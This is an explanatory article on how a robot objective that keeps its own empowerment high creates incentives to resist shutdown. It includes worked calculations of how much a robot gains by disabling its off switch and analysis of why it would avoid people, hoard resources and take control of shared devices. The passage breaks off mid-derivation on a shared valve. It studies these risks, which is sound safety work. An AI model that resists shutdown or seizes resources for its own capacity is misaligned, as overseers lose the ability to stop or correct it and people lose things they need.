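# Power-seeking risks from giving a robot an objective to keep its own empowerment high

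## What a self-empowerment term measures and why designers add one

In information theory, empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions could determine what that agent senses some time later. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a video game character. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005. Researchers have since proposed that a robot should keep its own empowerment high, so that it stays in working order and ready to act even when nobody has given it a task. The part of the robot's objective that rewards this is its self-empowerment term. A robot rewarded for its own capacity to affect the world may also be rewarded for staying switched on, or for holding on to things that people need. How serious this risk is depends on the details of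 the measure and on how a designer turns it into behaviour.

The idea began with *Empowerment* (2005), in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected that designers had to write and adjust a new utility function (a rule that scores situations) for each system and task. They wanted one function that would work for any body in any surroundings, and they noticed that many specific goals involve gaining more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move about, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. In the board game Othello, the player with more available moves is better off on average. In a companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, their rule of thumb for anyone who does not know what to do was to choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". They used examples from animals and people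 to motivate experiments in grid worlds, but the phrase also fairly describes what the measure rewards in a robot.

### Counting options in bits

Klyubin and colleagues took their definition from the theory of communication. A sender puts a signal into a channel, and a receiver gets a possibly garbled signal out at the other end. Mutual information measures how much the received signal reveals about the sent one. For empowerment, the robot's actions $A$ are the signal sent, its later sensor reading $S$ is the signal received, and the world is the wire between them:

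$$I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

$H(S)$ is the entropy of the reading, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the robot did. The result depends on how often the robot takes each action, so the definition uses the most favourable case. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the actions could produce, and this is the robot's empowerment:

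$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(S_{t+n};\, A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1} \mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the present state of the world and $n$ is the horizon, the number of time steps the robot looks ahead.

Suppose a robot can carry out 16 different action sequences within the horizon, and each ends in a different sensor reading, without noise. The sequence then determines the reading, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and empowerment is the largest possible $H(S)$. Entropy is largest when all 16 readings are equally likely, as they would be if the robot chose among its sequences uniformly at random, so its empowerment is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If the motors fail, the robot can still issue 16 sequences of commands, but they all end in the same reading, and its empowerment falls to $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

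If the sensor gives the same reading for both outcomes in each of eight pairs, the robot has eight distinguishable outcomes and 3 bits of empowerment. If the reading jumps at random among 16 values whatever the robot does, $H(S)$ and $H(S \mid A)$ are both 4 bits. Empowerment is then zero, because it counts only variation that the robot causes.

Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of reachable outcomes lowers it by one bit whether the robot starts with sixteen or sixteen thousand, while a complete breakdown reduces it to zero. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death and describe a natural drive of "death aversion" in an agent that maximises empowerment.

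With noise, the calculation needs an iterative method, usually the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which adjusts the action probabilities until the mutual information stops rising. Continuous readings, such as a position in metres, are also difficult because a noise-free robot could in principle distinguish infinitely many of them. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to safe reinforcement learning for mobile agents, handles this by adding a small noise term of fixed size. The noise contributes the same constant in every state, so it does not change which states score highest.

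### Having an option and acting on the score

The formula scores a state by what the robot could do from it, so a robot can score high without using its options. The action distribution that attains the maximum is used only to compute the score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about this calculation for a human. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate it with a cliff. An agent might prefer to stand at the edge because jumping off is one of its options there. It would not jump, because at the bottom it would be broken or would face a long climb back. If the agent's movements are noisy, the best position is slightly back from the edge, since an agent that may fall by accident cannot rely on the options it has there. This assumes that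 the agent's forward model, which predicts what each action leads to, is right about falls.

Salge and Polani describe two ways a robot can use its empowerment score to choose actions. In greedy maximisation, the robot predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest value. If an action could lead to several states, the robot averages over them. In planned maximisation, the robot computes empowerment for every state of the world, or for some subset, and works out a sequence of actions that leads to the highest-scoring state. They call planned maximisation infeasible in general, and a large world does have too many states to evaluate them all.

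Greedily maximising empowerment is enough to produce behaviour that looks purposeful. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated a cart with a hinged pole on top, a standard test in control engineering. The controller could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and for the empowerment calculation its sensor reported only the pole's angle, in 101 bins. For each starting state, they computed the effect of all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes. If the pole began at rest beyond a critical angle, no sequence changed where it ended up, so empowerment was zero. Near the upright position, empowerment was close to its maximum. A controller that always chose the push leading to the state with higher empowerment kept the pole balanced, although nobody had specified that as a goal. Some states in which the pole was leaning and moving scored about 0.07 bits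 more than the upright one, but the controller could not reach them by its own actions.

Robots that maximise empowerment over only the next few steps can also get stuck. Salge and Polani describe a game by Guckelsberger and Salge (2016) in which a companion character, maximising only its own two-step empowerment, would not enter a narrow corridor because doing so lowered its score. If there had been a large hall at the far end, a planner that searched far enough ahead to reach it might well have gone through. The same term can therefore produce cautious or exploratory behaviour, depending on how far ahead the robot searches.

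Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, often use an estimate of empowerment as a reward during training. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a reward as a discounted sum over future steps, which lets the learner accept fewer options now for more later. In this version, the learner can directly raise only the mutual information that its actual behaviour produces, which is at most equal to its empowerment. The reward therefore partly favours using options, whereas the agent in the cliff example only holds them.

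These procedures maximise empowerment rather than just keep it high, because none of them sets a level at which the robot has enough. Suppose the robot with 4 bits could move to a position worth 5. A maximiser would move unless another part of its objective outweighed the gain. A robot designed only to keep at least 3 bits would have no reason to move, and the term would affect its choices only when something threatened to take it below 3. Both robots have a reason to avoid breaking down, but only the maximiser always has a reason to seek more empowerment.

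Published proposals blur the distinction between maintaining empowerment and maximising it. Salge and Polani propose maximising the robot's own empowerment, and use the softer phrase "maximizing, or at least preserving" for the human's. They write that a physical robot Leu and colleagues built in 2013 to follow a person "tried to maintain its own empowerment". But the mechanism they show steered the robot using the slope of a map of empowerment values, scaled by the distance to the person. The slope steers the robot towards higher empowerment whether it currently has 3 bits or 5. A designer who speaks of maintaining empowerment may therefore still be using a formula that maximises it.

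### What counts as an option

Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the calculation and the choice of sensors a second, less obvious one. Together, these choices determine what the robot treats as an option.

The horizon determines how much of the world affects the score. In an open grid where the agent can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that $n$-step empowerment is $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$, the logarithm of the number of cells within reach. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is about 5.93 bits. With a horizon of one step, a robot shut in a small room can score the same as one in an open field, provided no wall is directly next to it. A longer horizon lets more distant walls, tools and dangers affect the score, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially, from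 3,125 at five steps to nearly ten million at ten.

A very long horizon can make the measure useless in a small world. In a maze of a hundred cells, a robot with a hundred steps can reach every cell from any other, so each position scores $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits, and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any structure in the world. This offers little reassurance, because a robot in an open environment would presumably discover many more things worth controlling before every position scored the same.

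Empowerment counts only the differences between outcomes that the agent's sensors can detect. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box in their grid world. When the agent could push the box and perceive where it was, five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, because each final position of the agent could now go with several positions of the box. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as though the box were absent. The agent had the same physical influence on the world in both cases, but an agent maximizing empowerment would have a reason to stay near the box only if it could perceive it.

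The designer of a robot with many sensors therefore has to choose which readings the empowerment term covers. The term will reward a robot that senses only its position for mobility, as Salge and Polani note, and might also reward a robot with a camera for the views it can reach. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent seeks to control. Leaving out a component removes the direct reward for controlling it, but the robot still has an indirect reason to control it if that component affects something the robot does sense.

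A robot's empowerment score also depends on its world model. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in the world as it really works, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A robot can only act on the subjective kind. If it wrongly believes that a lever does nothing, the lever adds nothing to its score, and a lever that it only imagines could add a lot.

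Most of the earlier calculations also assumed that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation* instead uses a closed-loop version of empowerment, in which later actions can respond to what happens along the way, and gives its upper limit as the number of steps multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions available at each step. With five actions and ten steps, the limit is about 23 bits. A robot with more actions has a higher limit. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that an agent can raise its empowerment by getting to better places or by modifying its own sensors and actuators.

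### Why give the robot a term of its own

The 2005 and 2008 papers presented empowerment mainly as a hypothesis about organisms and their evolution. Salge and Polani proposed using it in robots that live and work among people. They started from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must avoid harming humans, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots cannot reliably interpret a word such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. So Salge and Polani proposed three channel capacities that would produce behaviour in the spirit of the laws without relying on language.

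Robot empowerment measures how much the robot's actions can affect what its own sensors detect, and it stands in for the law of self-protection. Human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what that person senses. The robot acts to raise it, for instance by not blocking the person's way, and it corresponds loosely to the law against harm. Human-to-robot transfer empowerment measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot's sensors detect, and it stands in for the law of obedience. Salge and Polani added it because a robot with only the other two terms might drift away from the person, and because a person can learn to direct a robot that responds predictably to their movements.

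The main reason given for the robot's own empowerment term is self-preservation. A robot that has toppled over, got stuck or run out of power can do little or nothing that its sensors will register, so its empowerment is at or near zero. The term therefore discourages these states without the designer having to anticipate each way of failing and write a penalty for it. The term also favours readiness. Salge and colleagues observe that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even without a bottle to open. Similarly, a robot in a well-connected spot with its arm free can respond to more of the requests that might come next. The formula also stays the same when the body changes, so a designer can apply it to a wheeled robot and a walking one without inventing a new reward for each.

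Salge and Polani wanted to fill practical gaps too. A generic preference can guide a robot that has no current task, or decide between two actions that would complete its task equally well. They also criticise the usual safety measure, a switch that stops everything, as crude when the robot is performing a vital function.

These are sensible engineering reasons, but they do not support using the term alone. Salge and colleagues concede that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal state that is low in empowerment. For example, a rescue robot sometimes has to enter a narrow gap that limits its options. In practice, a designer combines the self-empowerment term with a task or with terms for people, and its effect depends on its weight relative to theirs.

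Salge and Polani say they do not claim that the heuristics are a "complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior", and they treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main mission. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, which includes a 2017 interview with Salge, notes that empowerment might seem to produce autonomous systems that pursue only their own interests. Salge's answer was to have the robot look after a human partner's empowerment as well as its own.

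### Simulations, games and laboratory robots

Most of the early demonstrations were in simulation. Besides the cart and pole, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) used empowerment to balance a double pendulum and stabilise a bicycle. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent move and place blocks, and the structures it built reflected its body. Guckelsberger and colleagues combined a companion character's empowerment with the player's in a dungeon adventure game.

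Early work on physical robots was modest. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues laid a Sony AIBO robot dog on a desk and had it tilt its head to a random angle every two seconds for 1,000 actions. An infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, which at intervals was a book. They tested whether information about the book would increase the robot's calculated empowerment, and it did. But the robot chose its movements at random, not to raise its empowerment. The follower robot of Leu and colleagues did act on its own empowerment, which led it to keep away from walls and avoid a narrow passage, while a hard-coded routine made it follow the person.

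The main obstacle to using empowerment on robots was the amount of computation it required. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) judged the standard method too slow for a robot to run as it moves, and proposed a faster one. Two years later, Salge told Quanta Magazine that his group had not put the combined human-and-robot scheme on any real robot, because the empowerment values were hard to compute far ahead in a rich environment.

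Much of the research since then has focused on computing empowerment more efficiently and on using it in learning. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the classical controller as a loop that estimates the capacity at the current state, finds the direction in which it rises fastest, acts in that direction, and repeats. It then combines this loop with predictive control, which plans over a moving window of time. Schneider and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), used empowerment to pre-train policies before the learner is given a specific task. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that use empowerment, or a related measure, to help a learner explore or discover distinct skills.

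An exploration reward of that sort is less of a commitment than a self-empowerment term in a working robot's objective, because the designer can remove it when training ends, although the habits learned from it may persist. *C-STEP*, which deals with mobile agents and safety, is closer to what Salge and Polani had in mind.

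## Why the robot guards against shutdown and avoids unpredictable people

A self-empowerment term gives a robot a reason to stay switched on, even if its designer never thought about the switch. Once the robot is switched off, all its action sequences lead to the same outcome, as they do when its motors fail, so its empowerment is zero. Zero is the lowest possible score, so Salge and Polani add no separate penalty for breakdown.

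The score also drops before the robot is switched off, because empowerment depends on what the robot could bring about over the next $n$ steps. A state from which shutdown is likely within those steps therefore scores low. A person reaching for the off switch lowers the score just as the risk of an accidental fall does at the cliff edge, even though the robot still works perfectly.

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), contrast maintaining empowerment with a more ordinary goal, staying charged. A robot can be switched off with a full battery, so a reward for staying charged gives it no reason to avoid the switch. But switching it off always reduces its empowerment to zero. They conclude that a robot maintaining its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". They deduced this from the definition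 of empowerment and did not run an experiment with a switch. They apply the conclusion both to robots that only maintain their empowerment and to those that maximise it.

The empowerment literature mostly treats self-preservation as desirable, but it is a problem in a robot that people may need to stop. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) observes that a physical agent drifts towards terminal states unless it works against the drift, and proposes that drives such as empowerment make it more likely that the agent can meet its future needs.

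### What a switch costs in bits

A small calculation shows how large the incentive is. Take a robot with $n$ action sequences that lead to $n$ different sensor readings. Suppose it expects that, with probability $p$, someone will switch it off before it can act, and that its sensors will then give a single "off" reading whatever it would have done. Write $h(p)$ for the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the shutdown happens. If the robot picks its sequences uniformly at random, then

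$$H(S) = h(p) + (1-p)\log_2 n \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(S \mid A) = h(p).$$

The uncertainty about the shutdown appears in both terms and cancels when one subtracts them. No other distribution over the sequences does better, so the robot's empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = (1-p)\log_2 n.$$

With $n = 16$ and $p = 0.25$, $H(S)$ is about 3.81 bits, $H(S \mid A)$ is about 0.81 bits, and empowerment is 3 bits. If the robot can disable the switch, doing so reduces $p$ to zero and raises empowerment to 4 bits. A greedy maximiser will therefore disable the switch unless another action or another part of its objective offers more.

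The gain from disabling the switch is $p\log_2 n$, which grows with the number of things the robot can do. At the same 25% risk, a robot with 1,024 distinguishable outcomes would gain 2.5 bits. Even at $p = 0.01$, the robot with 16 outcomes would gain 0.04 bits, and a pure maximiser would disable the switch for that if no other action offered a larger gain. A robot designed only to keep at least 3 bits would leave the switch alone at $p = 0.25$, when its score would be exactly 3 bits. It would have a reason to disable the switch at $p = 0.3$, when its score would be 2.8 bits.

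The result rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of shutdown is the same whichever sequence the robot chooses. If some sequences took it out of reach of the switch, it could keep part of the lost capacity by using those.
- The shutdown comes before the robot's actions have had any effect. If it moves first and its position sensor keeps working after the motors stop, the final reading still reveals something about what it did, and the loss is smaller.
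- The "off" reading differs from all the others. If it looked the same as one of the 16 ordinary outcomes, empowerment would be slightly lower, at about 2.93 bits.
- Nobody switches the robot back on within the horizon.
- Disabling the switch costs nothing. If the robot had to break its gripper to do it and this left only eight outcomes, it would have $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits afterwards and would have gained nothing.

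The value of $p$ is also the robot's own estimate, so a robot that does not know what the switch does has no reason to touch it.

Anything that lowers $p$ raises the score, including tampering with the switch, moving out of reach or locking a door. The designer presumably hoped the robot would lower $p$ by working well enough that nobody wants to switch it off. But disabling the switch reduces $p$ to zero, which good behaviour can't do as long as people can change their minds.

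### The shutdown zone in simulation

Salge and Polani computed how a safety shutdown changes a robot's empowerment. In their simulation, a person and a robot share a flat space with obstacles, and a safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever it is within a fixed distance of the person. They calculated the robot's empowerment at each position it could occupy, looking three time steps ahead. To account for the person's movement, they sampled 2,000 random paths the person might take.

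Empowerment was zero inside the shutdown zone and much reduced around it. A robot just outside the zone could still move freely, but its empowerment was lower because the person might step towards it and turn it off.

Salge and Polani then changed only the robot's model of the person, replacing it with a more accurate one in which the person tended to walk towards the upper left of the map. The area where empowerment vanished shifted accordingly, and the contrast between good and bad positions became sharper. They conclude that a robot could keep high empowerment closer to a predictable person if it stayed on the side the person was moving away from.

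Better prediction therefore changed where the robot lost empowerment but did not eliminate the loss. A robot that cannot predict which way a person will walk has to treat every nearby position as somewhat risky. If it can predict this, it may stand safely behind the person, but it also has a clearer reason to move out of the person's path. With a model that good, the robot could presumably also predict when someone was about to switch it off.

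The simulation mapped empowerment scores, but the robot did not use the map to move. A robot that moved towards higher empowerment on this map would leave the area around the person, much as Guckelsberger and colleagues' game companion kept out of the player's line of fire. The robot could not have disabled the shutdown mechanism, because the shutdown distance was fixed and the robot could only move.

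### A follower robot with an emergency stop

The physical robot that follows a person shows how a safety stop can enter an empowerment calculation. Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) gave it a stereo camera to locate the person and a laser scanner to detect obstacles. They trained a statistical model on 950 recorded data points to predict how wheel speeds changed the robot's position and orientation. The planner used this model to calculate empowerment at sample points across the room, and open floor generally scored higher than corners and places near obstacles.

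Part of the reason was the robot's emergency stop, a separate hardware module that cut power to the wheels when the laser scanner detected an obstacle dangerously close ahead. When the planner explored possible paths, it therefore assumed that any movement into an obstacle would leave the robot where it had started. Near a wall, several commands had the same result, so empowerment fell. When the robot followed the map, it steered around obstacles and chose a position that was as far from the person as the spot directly behind them but offered more ways to move next.

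One robot's safety stop lowered its empowerment score in certain places, and the robot acted on that score. The result was harmless and useful, because it discouraged the robot from driving at walls until the stop cut its power. The planner could not interfere with the stop, because it could command only wheel speeds and the stop was wired directly to the robot.

The robot's behaviour around the person is much weaker evidence. It kept at least a metre away because Leu and colleagues set the score to zero by hand within that distance. Neither keeping this distance nor following the person came from empowerment, and the robot's learned model did not include how the person behaved.

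### Unpredictable people as noise

A person who can't switch a robot off can still lower its empowerment by being unpredictable. Suppose someone standing next to the robot with 16 outcomes unpredictably nudges it half the time, and each nudge changes the intended reading to the next one along, with the last changing to the first. The robot can still make all 16 readings equally likely, so $H(S)$ is 4 bits, but each action now leads to either of two equally likely readings, so $H(S \mid A)$ is 1 bit. Empowerment is therefore 3 bits, the same as with a 25% risk of shutdown.

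Salge, Glackin and Polani tested this in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013) with two simulated discs on a flat surface. One disc maximised its empowerment. At each time step it accelerated at a constant rate and could choose only how far to turn, up to 45 degrees either way. The second disc started out heading towards it. In one condition the second disc went straight ahead, and the maximiser's model predicted this correctly. In another, the second disc turned at random. Collisions pushed the discs apart like rubber balls but did no damage.

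The maximiser looked four steps ahead. For each position it considered, the simulation ran all 625 four-turn sequences, with five possible turns at each step, ten times each and estimated how strongly the turns determined its final position and velocity. The maximiser then took the turn that led to the highest estimate. Only three of the plotted paths ended in a collision when the other disc moved at random, but most did when it moved predictably.

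Collisions were harmless, so the maximiser was avoiding unpredictability when it kept its distance. In some positions a collision even raised its empowerment, because the rebound gave it extra speed and let it reach more places. The effect was larger when it could predict where the rebound would send it. A robot working on this principle might therefore bump into a person who walks in a straight line while avoiding a child who runs about. Salge and colleagues note that the maximiser would have avoided all collisions if they had slowed it down or broken its motors, and they suggest that a designer could get this behaviour by giving it a model in which collisions break it.

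They also expected the result to carry over to people. They imagined a robot that assists a person and uses its empowerment to avoid getting too close, because people are hard to predict. They speculated that in a crowded shopping street, a robot could work nearer to a particular person if it understood how that person was about to move.

The robot's avoidance of people depends on how well its model predicts them, and the empowerment measure does not distinguish a person who behaves erratically from one the robot has not yet learned to predict. Salge and Polani therefore suggest that a robot that learns as it goes might at first be averse to other agents, and that it would need something like the socialisation of animals and children. As the robot gained experience, a person's habits would reduce its empowerment less. Limiting what people can do would also make them easier to predict, though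 none of these simulations gave the agent a way to do that.

### Reasons to stay close, and switches beyond the horizon

Salge and Polani say that empowerment gives a robot no direct incentive to approach people or avoid them. Someone who repairs or recharges the robot could attract it, provided its model extends far enough into the future to include the benefit.

The formula from the switch example can show how these effects trade off. Suppose that, if the robot with 16 outcomes is alone, its battery has a 50% chance of failing before it can act. Its empowerment is then 2 bits. If it stays with a technician who would always recharge it in time but has a 25% chance of switching it off, its empowerment is higher, at 3 bits. It would rise to 4 bits if the robot disabled the switch and the technician went on recharging it. Needing people gives the robot a reason to keep them nearby and willing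 to help. This could restrain it from tampering with the switch if they would notice and stop helping, but the switch would still lower its empowerment.

A short horizon can also delay the robot's resistance to shutdown. If a person needs ten time steps to cross the room and reach the switch, a robot that looks five steps ahead sets $p$ to zero and acts as though the switch did not exist. When the person comes within five steps, the score drops and the robot has a reason to respond. It may then have too little time, since disabling the switch could take longer than the person needs to press it. A robot that happened to be beside the switch could still act.

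A robot with a longer horizon takes more possible shutdowns into account, but a temporary shutdown reduces its empowerment less. In Klyubin and colleagues' open grid, an agent with a horizon of five steps has about 5.93 bits of empowerment. If it knows that it will be off for three of those steps, it can reach only 13 cells and has about 3.70 bits, a loss of more than 2 bits. With a horizon of 50 steps, the same three-step pause reduces empowerment by less than 0.2 bits. A permanent shutdown at the start would reduce it to zero with either horizon. A robot that looks far ahead and expects people to switch it back on soon would have little reason to resist a brief pause for maintenance.

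Guckelsberger and Salge concede that switching off an ordinary robot usually does it little harm, because few robots need to repair themselves continuously. They still count deactivation as a kind of death because the robot can't end it and has to rely on someone else to do so. How bad a shutdown is for the robot therefore depends on whether it expects someone to switch it back on, and how soon.

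### From keeping away to disabling the switch

In the experiments, agents kept away from things that would have reduced their empowerment. In the disc simulation, the agent avoided another agent, and the physical robot avoided walls and obstacles. In Salge and Polani's simulation, the scores alone favoured leaving the area around the person. None of these systems could have disabled a switch.

Keeping away from people could itself be a safety problem. If the only switch is on the robot's back, a robot that moves away whenever someone approaches makes shutdown harder, using only the ordinary movements of any mobile robot. The observed behaviour would need to change little to become this one, because Salge and Polani's map already shows the scores that would produce it.

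The robot would disable its off switch only if several further conditions held. Its model would have to include the switch and what it does, and its actions would have to be able to affect the switch. The shutdown would have to fall within the horizon. The robot would also have to find the right sequence of actions, which a greedy controller might miss if the early steps, such as crossing the room or opening a panel, did not raise its score. Finally, nothing else in its objective could outweigh the gain. Under these conditions, the same formula that makes the robot steer around a wall would make it disable the switch.

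Some experimental evidence suggests that agents of this kind will alter hazards as well as avoid them. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, the block-moving agent also faced lava that would kill it. It used the blocks to dam or contain the lava, which kept it alive and made more of its world accessible. No one had told it to build a barrier or given it a penalty for dying. This is limited evidence about shutdown, because lava is not a safety device and the agent had an exact model of a very simple world. But the agent's score depended only on what it would still be able to do afterwards, not on why a hazard was there or who put it there.

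A designer can leave the off switch out of the robot's model or put it where the robot cannot reach it. Leu and colleagues did the latter by wiring the emergency stop separately from the planner. Either safeguard is easier to guarantee for a planner that controls two wheels than for a robot with arms that learns its model from experience. Such a robot might learn about the switch by seeing someone press it on another machine, or by losing power and later finding that its records stop at the moment a person touched its back.

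## Why the robot takes resources and control that people also need

A self-empowerment objective rewards a robot for protecting the capacity it already has, for example by guarding its off switch. It also rewards the robot for acquiring more, because energy, tools, open doors and good information all let it bring about more outcomes that it can sense. People lose only when they need the same things, so the size of the problem depends on how much the robot gains from each further resource and whether its gain interferes with anyone.

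### How resources become bits

Energy lets the robot act for longer. On the open grid that Klyubin and colleagues used, a robot with a ten-step horizon but only enough charge for five moves has 5.93 bits of empowerment, the same as a robot with a five-step horizon. With enough charge for ten moves, it can reach 221 cells and has about 7.79 bits. Charge for an eleventh move doesn't increase its empowerment, because the robot could not use it within the horizon.

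Access to more places raises a robot's empowerment. Suppose a robot can reach 16 positions in one room. A key to a second room with 16 more positions doubles its possible outcomes to 32, which adds one bit of empowerment. A key to a third room of the same size raises the total to 48, which adds only about 0.58 bits.

A tool can multiply the number of outcomes a robot can reach rather than add to it. If a remote control lets the robot leave a lamp on or off wherever it ends up, each of its 16 positions becomes two distinguishable outcomes, so the total doubles to 32 and the robot's empowerment rises by one bit. A second remote control for a second lamp doubles the total again.

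Information affects empowerment because empowerment measures only what the robot can bring about predictably. Suppose one of two levers raises a lift and the other lowers it, but the robot does not know which is which. To the robot, either lever is equally likely to raise or lower the lift, so the levers give it zero bits of empowerment. Labeling one of them would give it one bit without any change to the machinery. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* gives a similar example, in which an agent that can step in four directions on an infinite grid has two bits if it knows where it is and none if it has no idea. Knowing more about the present state of the world can raise an agent's empowerment but never lower it.

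### How much the next unit is worth

Suppose the robot can set each of $m$ lamps on or off and can see them all. It can produce $2^m$ patterns, so the lamps give it

$$\log_2 2^m = m \text{ bits}.$$

Each additional lamp the robot controls doubles the number of patterns it can make, and the logarithm turns each doubling into a gain of one bit. The hundredth lamp is therefore worth as much to the robot as the first. The logarithm doesn't make the robot lose interest as it acquires more, although people often expect it to.

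A pool of identical units works differently. If the robot has $M$ units of fuel and the only thing that matters is how many it burns, it can burn any number from none to $M$. It then has $M+1$ outcomes and

$$\log_2(1+M) \text{ bits}.$$

The first unit adds 1 bit, the second about 0.58, the tenth about 0.14 and the hundredth about 0.014. Each further unit adds less, but always more than zero. A robot with 15 units needs 16 more to gain another bit, and a robot with 1,023 needs 1,024 more.

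If collecting each unit of fuel takes time or effort equivalent to 0.01 bits, a robot maximising this score stops after 143 units. If it takes the equivalent of 0.001 bits, the robot stops after 1,442. A more capable robot would presumably find collecting easier, so it would collect more under the same objective. With independent lamps, the robot has no such stopping point as long as each lamp takes the equivalent of less than one bit. A robot designed only to keep at least 3 bits would need just three lamps or seven units of fuel.

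The horizon affects which of the two formulas applies. If the robot has time to flip only one switch, the formula for the pool applies, and $m$ lamps give it $m+1$ outcomes, one for each lamp it could flip and one for leaving them all alone. If it has time to flip every switch, the lamps give it $m$ bits. A robot that looks further ahead, or has more arms, therefore gets more empowerment from the same devices and has a stronger reason to acquire more of them.

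These calculations leave out what a unit would be worth to anyone else. The robot's fifteenth unit of fuel adds about 0.09 bits to its score, while the same unit might give a person who has none a full bit. The self-empowerment term includes only the robot's 0.09 bits. How much a second term for people would correct this depends on how the two terms are weighted.

### An agent that rebuilt its world

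Salge, Glackin and Polani's block world is the closest thing to an experiment on what an empowerment maximiser does with material. The first experiment in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* used a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. Each turn, the agent could move, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it, and it could carry one block at a time. The program scored a state by trying 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and counting the different positions where the agent ended up. The agent then took the action that led to the highest count.

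The researchers tested the same rule on agents with three different bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and then stacked the blocks into staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent had no use for blocks, so it dug them out and destroyed them, clearing the middle of the world and often leaving the corners. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was because it could not have got out of any hole it dug, although its score still counted the positions it could reach by digging.

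In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up a block, carried it to the stream, put it over the lava and crossed. The agent chose only one action at a time, but apparently each one raised its score. Holding a block gave it more options, and placing the block gave it more still. Even a greedy controller may therefore gather material.

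At each turn of typical runs, Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have in the original agent's place. The world that the climbing agent had built by turn 1,000 gave the other two bodies less empowerment than it gave the climber. The flying agent's cleared world also suited the other bodies badly. But the climber's half-finished structure suited a flyer well for about a hundred turns, and the world that the non-climbing agent left almost untouched gave both other bodies more empowerment than it gave the non-climber.

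A second agent with a similar body could use the first one's staircase and would benefit immediately. An agent with a different body might find that the first had destroyed what it needed, since a flyer clears away the blocks that a climber would build with. People and robots usually have different bodies, so a robot that rearranges a home or a warehouse to suit itself could make it less usable for people. This could happen even if the robot were not competing with them, because its score does not include their needs.

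Only one agent was in the world at a time, so the experiment does not show how two agents would behave together. The newcomers existed only in the calculation and could not have moved the blocks back. The score was also based only on the agent's position, so blocks mattered only as routes or obstacles.

### Sharing a device with a person

When a robot and a person both use a device, the person's use can lower the robot's score. Salge and Polani observe that control over a shared variable is a "limited resource", because if one agent has full control, the other has none. They noticed this when comparing two maps of the simulation in which a robot shuts down near a person. Near the edge of the shutdown zone, the person could determine whether the robot kept moving, so the person's transfer empowerment to the robot was higher there. The robot's own empowerment began to fall in the same area.

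They rewarded the robot for the person's influence on the robot's sensors, rather than for the robot's influence on the person's sensors, partly to avoid giving it an incentive to take control away from the person. But a self-empowerment term can also create that incentive whenever the robot senses something that a person also controls.

Take a valve that is either open or closed. The robot can toggle it or leave it alone. Before the robot reads the final position, the person toggles it with probability $q$, and the robot does not see this happen. If the robot toggles half the time at random, the final position is equally likely to be open or closed, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit, the most a two-way reading can carry. Once the robot's action is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the person toggled the valve, which is

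$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

The robot's empowerment over the valve is therefore

$$\mathfrak{E} = 1 - h(q).$$

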